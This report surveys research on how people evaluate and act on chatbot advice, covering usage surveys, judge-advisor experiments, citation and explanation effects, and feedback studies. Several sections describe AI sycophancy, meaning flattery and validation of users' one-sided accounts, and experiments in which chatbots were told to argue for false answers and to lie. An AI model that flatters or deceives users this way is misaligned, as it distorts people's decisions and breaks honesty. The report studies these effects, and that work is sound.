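# How users evaluate and act on insights produced by conversational AI

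## What it means to take advice from a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots to look things up or get work done, but many also ask about personal matters, such as whether to take a job, how to answer a difficult relative or why they keep losing their temper. In this report, an "insight" is anything a chatbot offers as a reason to see or do something differently, whether it is advice, a diagnosis of the situation or a statement about the person who asked. Its value depends partly on the user, who has to judge it, decide whether to believe it, and act.

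### How many people ask

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots. One in five adults used them for medical advice, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

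Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a larger share, with 27% of internet-using US adults using chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, but this includes people who only wanted to amuse themselves. Of the 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices in the past six months, or about 10% of internet-using adults. This is close to Pew's figure, although the questions differ.

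British figures are higher than those from the US. A poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, found that 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, rising to 42% among Generation Z, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. Some of the gap with the US probably comes from wording, since "personal guidance" covers more than emotional support, and the 31% is a share of regular users only. Enock and Margetts also recruited online, and 89% of their respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good.

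Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller share. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of those requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Asking for personal advice is therefore fairly common among chatbot users, even though it accounts for a small share of their conversations.

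### From the question to the consequences

Suppose someone accepted an invitation to a close friend's wedding, but a bad week at work left them exhausted, so they stayed home and sent a text that evening. The friend has been short with them since. The person asks a chatbot whether they owe an apology, hoping to hear that they don't. That preference, which they had before consulting anyone, is their initial leaning.

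The guest first asks the chatbot, and how they ask shapes the answer because the chatbot has only their account to go on. If they describe the exhausting week but leave out that the friend had asked them to give a reading at the ceremony, the reply will address a milder offence than the real one. Then the guest reads the reply. It may run to several paragraphs with points on both sides, and they may dwell on the sentence about needing rest and skim the one about the friend's feelings. Next they judge whether the reply makes sense and whether the chatbot knows enough to say it. They may then update a belief, moving from "probably not" to "probably yes" on whether they owe an apology. Acting is a separate step, since a person can agree that they owe an apology and never write it. Finally, the guest lives with the result, whether or not the friend forgives them, and never learns what would have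 happened had they done the opposite.

No single research method covers all of this. Chat logs record the question and the reply, but not what the user does after the conversation ends. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user responses to chatbot answers. They had to count users as accepting an answer if they carried on without checking or disputing it, whatever they privately thought. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Experiments can measure beliefs before and after advice, but usually on questions the researchers chose. Follow-up surveys can record whether people acted on advice, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to admit.

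### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists had a way of measuring the updating step long before chatbots existed. In a judge-advisor experiment one participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Suppose the question is how many guests came to a wedding. The judge says 40, the adviser says 60, and the judge settles on 50. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the judge has moved:

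weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

A judge who stays at the initial answer of 40 scores 0, and one who moves to the advised 60 scores 1. If *w* is the weight, the same formula makes the final answer a weighted average of the advice and the initial answer: final = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × initial.

Most people move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, which means moving 20% to 30% of the way from the initial estimate to the advice. They also argue that this average hides what individual judges do. In their model, a judge declines the advice, adopts it outright or compromises, and only those who compromise do any averaging. If half of all judges decline, a tenth adopt and the remaining 40% move 0.4 of the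 way, the mean weight is 0.10 + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.26, although no judge moved a quarter of the way.

Whether a weight of 0.26 is too low depends on how accurate the adviser is. *Context of advice* sets out the usual standard, which is that an adviser at least as accurate as the judge deserves at least equal weight, because independent errors partly cancel. If neither estimate is systematically high or low, and each has an error variance (the average squared error) of σ², then an equal-weight average has a variance of σ²/2. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.25 gets a variance of (0.75² + 0.25²)σ², or 0.625σ². That is better than the σ² from ignoring the adviser, but it misses a quarter of the possible improvement.

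Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so the judge knows what led to 40 but not what led to 60. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* acknowledges that participants would earn more in these experiments by taking more advice, but argues that some discounting is sensible in the world they live in, where trusting too easily can turn out very badly.

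The two accounts have different implications for chatbots. If people discount advice because it comes without reasons, a chatbot should meet much less resistance, since it gives reasons at length. If they discount advice out of caution, resistance should persist for as long as they suspect that the chatbot might mislead them.

The weight of advice is also undefined when the adviser agrees with the judge, because the formula's denominator is zero. This case matters a great deal with chatbots. Agreement may still make the judge more confident, and a guest who hoped to hear that no apology was due may decide not to apologize because the chatbot agreed.

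### Trust, reliance, calibration and uptake

Biswas and Lin distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, as is standard in research on people and machines. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires that ask whether an adviser seems competent and honest. Reliance means using advice in a judgement or decision, whatever the person says about trust. The guest might say in a survey that chatbots know nothing about friendship and still change their mind because of what one wrote.

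Survey answers suggest that people's trust in chatbots doesn't always match their use of them. Between 63% and 70% of respondents told Enock and Margetts that they trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, but only 38% said so about personal relationships. Yet almost a third of regular users ask chatbots for personal support. Some of them presumably do trust chatbots on relationships, so the figures don't prove that individuals are inconsistent, but stated trust is still a poor measure of use.

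Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on an adviser and how often the adviser is right. A user can be well calibrated overall and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and two users each follow 80 of its answers. One follows exactly the 80 correct answers, while the other picks at random and follows about 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. The wedding case is harder to assess because it is not obvious what would count as the right answer, or when the guest would find out.

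Uptake means doing what the chatbot advised after the conversation is over. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75.6% of the people whom a chatbot had advised on health, careers or relationships said they had followed the advice. But uptake does not establish reliance, because someone who already meant to apologise, and does so after the chatbot recommends it, has followed the advice without needing it.

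### From numerical forecasts to conversation

Before chatbots, research on machine advice mostly concerned algorithms that produced a number or a yes-or-no recommendation, and its two best-known findings differ on whether people resist or favor such advice. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate, a pattern that became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. These results conflict less than their names suggest, because people in the first case had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while those in the second were responding to a label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even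 When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes people in this literature as trusting computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

It is unclear how far either finding applies to chatbots. A forecast of 60 gives the judge one number to accept or reject, whereas a chatbot gives arguments, answers objections and can change its position when the user pushes back. Jones and colleagues point out that this extra information could help or mislead users. It gives them more evidence of the adviser's competence, but it also exposes them to rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority, any of which may persuade them without informing them.

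Conversation also undermines the independence that made averaging worthwhile in the classic experiment, where the adviser normally forms an estimate without knowing the judge's. A chatbot replies to a message that often reveals what its writer hopes to hear ("I was completely worn out, so it's fine that I stayed home, right?"). If the reply leans the same way as a result, its errors resemble the user's own. When two estimates have the same error variance σ² and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their simple average has an error variance of σ²(1 + *r*)/2. A second opinion therefore halves the error variance when *r* is 0, but removes only a tenth of it when *r* is 0.8. In the second case, the user may feel that they have consulted someone else even though the reply added little independent information.

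### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Researchers call it social sycophancy when the unwarranted approval is of the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim. An example would be assuring the guest that they did nothing wrong, based on only one side of the story.

Part of the explanation is how developers turn a language model into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies get high predicted scores. This procedure does not distinguish between a reply that people like because it is accurate and one that they like because it takes their side. Suppose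 that raters, choosing between two equally sound replies to the wedding question, pick the more comforting one 55 times in 100. The second model learns to score comforting replies higher, and many rounds of adjustment make the chatbot more comforting, even if nobody intends it to flatter users.

It is hard to say how much of a given chatbot's behaviour this explains, because developers combine several kinds of training. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. The company guesses that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and giving it only one side of a story, together make it harder for the model to stay neutral.

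Training can reduce sycophancy too. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios about relationships and had another instance of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. The resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new scenarios contributed, because so much else had changed between the two models.

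### What the user brings

Users often want a particular answer. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants biases how they search for and weigh evidence. For example, the guest asks the chatbot about burnout but never asks how it feels when a close friend doesn't turn up. In rationalisation, the person has already reached the conclusion on other grounds and looks for reasons to support it. The guest has decided not to apologise because the phone call would be embarrassing, and collects arguments about the importance of rest. Self-deception means forming or keeping a false belief because one wants it to be true, without admitting that motive to oneself. The guest ends up convinced that the friend didn't mind, despite weeks of curt replies.

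These are hard to tell apart from outside, and hard to distinguish from honest reflection. A message asking whether it was reasonable to stay at home could come from any of them, or from an ordinary wish for a second opinion. A chatbot can also give a comforting answer without being sycophantic. If the guest never mentions the reading they had promised to give, a reply that is fair to what they wrote may still excuse them for staying at home.

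## How users judge whether the advice is good

The wedding guest has to decide whether the reply is any good without being able to look up the answer. They can see how fluent and long it is, how sure it sounds, whether it gives reasons or links, and whether it matches what they already thought. They also know that a chatbot wrote it. Each of these is a cue, a visible feature people use to guess at a quality they can't observe. A cue is useful only if good answers have it more often than bad ones. Testing that requires questions with known answers, so much of the evidence comes from trivia and exam questions, and applying it to an apology takes some guesswork.

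### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which can serve as a measure of its internal confidence, but users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence of people who saw only the answer and the model's explanation. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first round, 122 people estimated the chance that each answer was right.

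To measure discrimination, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.6. The researchers also measured calibration error, which sorts the *N* judgements into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

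calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here *n* is the number of judgements in a band, and the sum runs over all the bands. Someone who gives each of ten answers a 90% chance of being right, when only six are, has an error of 0.3. People's errors were larger than the models', and on the exam questions this was mainly because people believed too many answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the error was about 0.29 both for people who expected to do well on a topic and for those who didn't.

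The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so a reader who trusts them would be wrong less often today, though the lower error rate doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### Length, confident wording and fluency

Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones. Short ones made them more confident than a bare answer with a phrase such as "I am sure". Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). The researchers suspect that training on human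 preferences contributes to the problem, because people tend to prefer detailed replies.

Readers understand and trust statements of confidence. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. But the explanations that models write by default poorly reflect their internal confidence, so a firm tone is weak evidence that the answer is right. Confident wording could be a better cue than length if it matched the model's internal confidence.

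Fluency is hard to study separately because nearly all chatbot replies are fluent, so the closest evidence here is about style. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice on eight personal-finance decisions, including credit card debt and travel insurance. They wrote each recommendation in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the measured tone of a certified financial planner, and the chatty manner of an online forum. Each of 285 US adults then rated four pieces of advice.

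Readers rated the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI style on a combined score for readability, clear reasoning and fit to the situation. They also worried less that it would mislead or harm someone. When they ranked all three versions of a new case, 47% put the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. All three versions gave the same recommendation, so this preference did not indicate whether the recommendation was sound. Some of the preference may reflect better writing, because GPT-5.3 produced the AI version and the researchers wrote the other two by hand. Independent readers also noticed potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions.

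Kapadia and colleagues found that high stakes raised people's concern about harm by 0.44 standard deviations, and that people were less concerned when an established financial principle could settle the matter. But the researchers never varied whether the advice was right, so it is unclear whether the extra concern would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Explanations and reasons

An explanation ought to help users judge an answer, because they can check whether it makes sense. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 US adults, who answered hard two-option questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

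| Share of people who gave Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. (Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.) On a seven-point scale for how well Theta had justified its answer, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones 5.51. Explanations also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave no sources, that share fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

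When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so some of the gap may come from the particular questions.

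The result was different for moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, presented 663 British adults with everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked their view on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, exchanged a few messages with a chatbot, and then read its recommendation to take the higher price. One group also read sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead, and a third read absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops are known to become sentient.

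The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons had no detectable further effect, although people who read them rated the advice higher and were more likely to say it had made them rethink. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough", and examine it closely only when something is obviously wrong.

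That may understate how much reasons matter. The reasons in this experiment may have been redundant, since anyone can work out what an extra $100 is worth, and the experiment tested only selfish recommendations. Length may also explain some of the contrast with Theta's explanations, since Steyvers and colleagues found that length had an effect on its own. Landes and colleagues padded the advice without reasons to match the length of the rest, whereas Theta's unexplained answers were a single sentence.

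### Citations

People also trust an answer more when it has citations, even if the citations are irrelevant or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten of their own questions to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment with a sample representative of the US population, likewise found that participants trusted answers with links more, even when the links were incorrect or invented.

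Few people look at what a citation points to. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Those who checked reported less trust. It isn't clear whether doubt prompted the check or a strange address caused the doubt.

### The label "AI"

The label "AI" applies to all of a chatbot's answers, so it can't help users tell the good ones from the bad. At most, it could help them choose between advisers. Without a label, people can't always tell whether a person or a model wrote what they are reading. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants correctly identified the source of a justification more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

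People say they are wary of moral advice labelled as coming from AI. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes a 2025 study by Myers and Everett, who found that this distrust was stronger when the advice was utilitarian, or aimed at the best overall outcome even at some people's expense. In other comparisons, however, people have rated a chatbot's moral advice above an expert's. Wariness also may not change how much the advice influences people. Landes and colleagues showed 189 British adults short passages of advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. The readers rated the philosopher as more reliable, 58 to 51 on a 100-point scale, but the advice affected their judgements about as much under either name.

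A bad track record changed the influence of a chatbot's advice no more than the label did. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, a chatbot gave half of the 490 participants useless answers before advising them on a dilemma. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version far lower than the helpful one, but when both later gave the same sensible advice, it influenced people by about the same amount.

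Kapadia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since trust in a piece of financial advice was by far the best predictor of willingness to follow it. However, their participants reported trust and willingness one after the other on the same questionnaire, and people who have just called advice trustworthy will probably also say they are comfortable following it. Landes and colleagues recorded the judgement itself. The two studies agree about the "AI" label, which had no clear effect on how people rated financial advice, although an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In experiments on personal conflicts, the AI label also didn't protect people from flattery.

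### Agreement with the user's own view

When an independent adviser agrees with a user, that is evidence that their shared answer is right. Suppose the user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the adviser on 80%. They agree on the right answer in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.8) and on the wrong one in 8% (0.4 × 0.2), so an answer they share is right 86% of the time. If the adviser merely repeats the user's view, a shared answer is right only 60% of the time, no better than the user alone. The user can't tell from a single reply which kind of adviser they have.

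People seem to rate advice partly by whether they agree with it. Landes and colleagues' British readers rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and selfish advice at 39. In the later laptop experiment, participants' average view before receiving any advice was well on the altruistic side, so the better-rated advice was probably closer to what most people already thought. The readers may also have been right that the altruistic advice was better. But in the experiment with 490 people, the selfish advice changed answers more, by an average of 22 points compared with 15, perhaps because people who start out altruistic have more room to move the other way.

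A chatbot can also agree with someone's conclusion but not with their reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to find out what 121 British and American adults valued, and worked out from the scores which option those values favoured in each of eight dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For a participant who cared more about friends than achievement, the three advisers replied as follows:

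- go, because being there shows that you care
- go, because turning up will strengthen your reputation
- stay home, because looking after a friendship includes not overextending yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. The one that shared their values but recommended the option they didn't favour got 40% of the choices. The other two advisers recommended the favoured option. The one whose reasons matched the participant's values got 31%, and the one whose reasons didn't got 29%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

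Park and colleagues suggest that people may value hearing an alternative argued from their own values. The result may also have a less interesting explanation. Two of the three advisers always recommended the option that the researchers thought the person favoured, and together they got 60% of the choices. People who liked that option could choose between two advisers, while people who preferred the other option had only one. Because the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, some of the people who picked the dissenting adviser may simply have agreed with it.

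The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. No adviser was clearly ahead on these tasks. Participants rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. These results show which adviser people would pick, but Park and colleagues didn't measure whose advice they would follow.

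### What users question in real conversations

Participants in experiments know they are expected to judge the answers. Biswas and Lin looked at what users did unprompted, in chats from 2023 to 2025 that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the replies questioned it. Some asked for support, as in "What is your source?", and others disputed the answer or offered a correction.

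Most of this questioning occurred in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. These sceptical conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12% of those that began with a search for information and 5% of those about writing. A plausible reason is that users quickly discover a wrong answer when a program fails, but get no similar sign that a paragraph is mediocre or a view of a friendship is one-sided.

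The wording of an answer was only loosely related to what users did next. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as after one that didn't, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For refusals, these figures were much higher, at 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for disputing. Overall, features of the answer predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance, and worse than the topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far along it was. These are associations, so they don't show that any particular phrase caused a user's reaction.

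The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals made mistakes, and correcting for them lowers the 32% to roughly 21%. Some platforms may also have dropped links when they exported the chats, so the 1.3% may be too low. The transcripts don't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong, or how many checked elsewhere without saying so.

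### What the remedies cost

If readers respond to confident wording, one remedy is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with existing data by keeping only the judgements where "I am not sure" accompanied answers with low model confidence and "I am sure" accompanied answers with high model confidence. Calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, but participants' own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate. Participants could now tell when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to improve on its answers. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The practical benefit therefore depends on whether users who doubt the model have a better source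 to consult.

Uncertainty wording can also discourage people from trusting good answers. *Human Trust in AI Search* reports that highlighting the system's confidence, whether high or low, made people less willing to trust and share its answers. Perhaps seeing a confidence level reminds readers that the system can be wrong. In the wedding case, a model could also express high confidence that no apology is due simply because nobody had told it about the reading.

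Sources do more to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but checking them takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement when Theta was right and cut it by 10 points when Theta was wrong. When the answer already came with an explanation, as a chatbot's usually does, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 6 points. People who opened at least one source spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. When Theta was wrong, they got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them, though people who click may also be more careful in general. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source.

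These sources were also unusually good, in that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In the experiments on citations, even worthless links raised trust, so a chatbot that adds links without checking them could leave users worse off. Good links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong, not only when it was right. It is hard to see what a link would verify on a question like whether to apologise to a friend.

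A third remedy is to make users commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system to make people think before they accept advice. Biswas and Lin, summarising earlier research, note that cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance but takes effort. Users who turned to a chatbot to save effort may not put up with it.

Advice can still sway people who have already committed to an answer. In the experiment with the potted plants, everyone answered the dilemma before using the chatbot, and their answers still moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100 afterwards. No comparison group skipped the first answer, so the experiment can't show whether committing made people harder to sway. If it does, it probably reduces the influence of good advice as well as bad. In most judge-advisor experiments, participants commit to an estimate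 first, and they usually give good advice less weight than it deserves.

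## Whether users learn when to trust a chatbot

Users might not need such remedies if experience taught them how far to trust a chatbot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users describe learning in roughly this way: they decide to trust an answer, act on it, see how it turns out and adjust. But adjusting works only if they find out whether the answer was right. In four experiments with just over 1,000 participants, Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people do and don't find out.

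### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions on their own and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and each had two options. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water (it falls). Ninety students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

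Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually for a minute or two, and answered them again. The adviser was a chatbot, except in part of the last experiment. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always, half the time or never argued for the right answer, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

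The measure of reliance was the share of people who switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first three experiments the results were:

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One they were unsure about (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
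| One they had right and were sure about (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One they had right and were sure about (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

### What feedback changed

When participants learned the correct answers, they relied much less on a chatbot that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Both differences, 95% against 61% and 67% against 21%, are statistically significant. Reliance on the chatbot that was right half the time fell in between, but wasn't significantly different from reliance on either of the other two.

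Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. Nearly everyone switched on the questions they were unsure about, which left little room for a difference to appear. The questions they were sure about are a better test. On those, 48% switched when the chatbot had always been wrong, against 38% in the other group. With about 50 people in each group, that gap is only about one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The true difference could even be 10 points in the other direction, which would still be far less than the 46 points found with feedback.

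The 67% is less reassuring because the chatbot was arguing for a wrong answer in that fifth conversation, against a right one that people had been about 95% sure of. So two thirds of those who had learned that the chatbot was reliable accepted its wrong answer. Feedback taught them how often the chatbot was right, but it didn't help them notice when it was wrong. Following a good adviser is still sensible if its errors are rare, even though it will occasionally lead to a mistake.

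Even with feedback, people relied on an unreliable chatbot more than they said they trusted it. After the chatbot gave four wrong answers in a row, participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% accepted its fifth answer when they were unsure of their own. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched to its answer by chance. Participants without feedback thought the chatbot that was always wrong had made more errors than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often.

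Feedback had a similarly partial effect in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports more than 1,300 participants across three experiments. In the third, half of the 450 participants received 20-cent bonuses and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the same participants received both the bonuses and the feedback, it is unclear which made them more careful.

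### Reliance starts high

People relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and gain trust as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, 83% of people accepted the chatbot's first answer when it contradicted theirs. After four right answers, 90% did, which is not a reliable increase. Acceptance was 55% after a mixed record.

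That comparison may hide some gain, because the chatbot's first answers were mostly true, while only half of its final ones were. A reanalysis with a fairer baseline showed a rise from 74% to 90%, which was only just reliable. The third experiment also suggests that feedback showing that a chatbot has been right can build trust. On questions people felt sure about, 67% followed a chatbot they knew had been right, compared with 38% who followed an equally accurate one without knowing its record. So people probably rely on a chatbot heavily from the start when they are unsure, which leaves feedback more room to increase reliance when they have a firm view of their own.

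The fourth experiment also compared chatbots with human advisers, using 386 American adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot in 83% of all conversations and with the human in 65%, including conversations where the adviser took the participant's side from the start. When the participant and adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the gap was wider, at 83% against 50%. A good record made the chatbot more persuasive (90% against 55% for a mixed record) but made no reliable difference for humans (51% against 45%).

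The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, so these results don't establish that people trust chatbots more than people they know. About half the time, the advisers had to argue against their own initial answer. Even when they were defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. For example, one said that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Participants who gave these advisers little credit for having been right may have been judging them sensibly.

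### Bare hints and full arguments

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants only a one-line hint naming the chatbot's answer, to test how much the conversation itself mattered. Overall, 17% switched answers after a hint and 42% after a conversation. With feedback, people also learned which hints to trust, with 25% switching if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong.

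Whether people learned more from conversations than from hints depends on the measure. In percentage points, a good track record made a bigger difference in conversations (46 points) than with hints (19). Measured in odds, as the researchers had planned, the two effects were not reliably different. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that people may simply learn how well a source predicts the right answer, as they would with a weather forecast. The chatbot's arguments make it more persuasive but may not build extra trust.

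### Whether true answers persuade better

Across the experiments, chatbots had a small advantage when arguing for the truth, winning people over 81% of the time compared with 71% for falsehoods, but the difference was too small for users to do without feedback. These figures count only conversations where the chatbot's record couldn't have given the answer away. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their initial answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure.

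Almost all of this came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it. That limits its practical value, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

There was no truth advantage with bare hints, so users seem to need an argument to recognize a weak position. The chatbot sometimes revealed that its position was weak by giving up, almost only when defending a falsehood. Without those conversations, the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remains.

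Participants who resisted a false claim didn't become warier of the chatbot that made it. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But by the fifth conversation, its record no longer mattered. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

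### Flattery and who resisted

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the chatbot flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds of persuading them were 1.55 times as high. When it did so in its first message, they were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, though, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. Flattery was also not essential. GPT-5, the chatbot in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

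People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were best at resisting the chatbot. A person one standard deviation higher on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to give in. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people with a low need for cognition followed the AI more. People who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right, but the chatbot persuaded them just as often as it persuaded others.

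### How far the results apply

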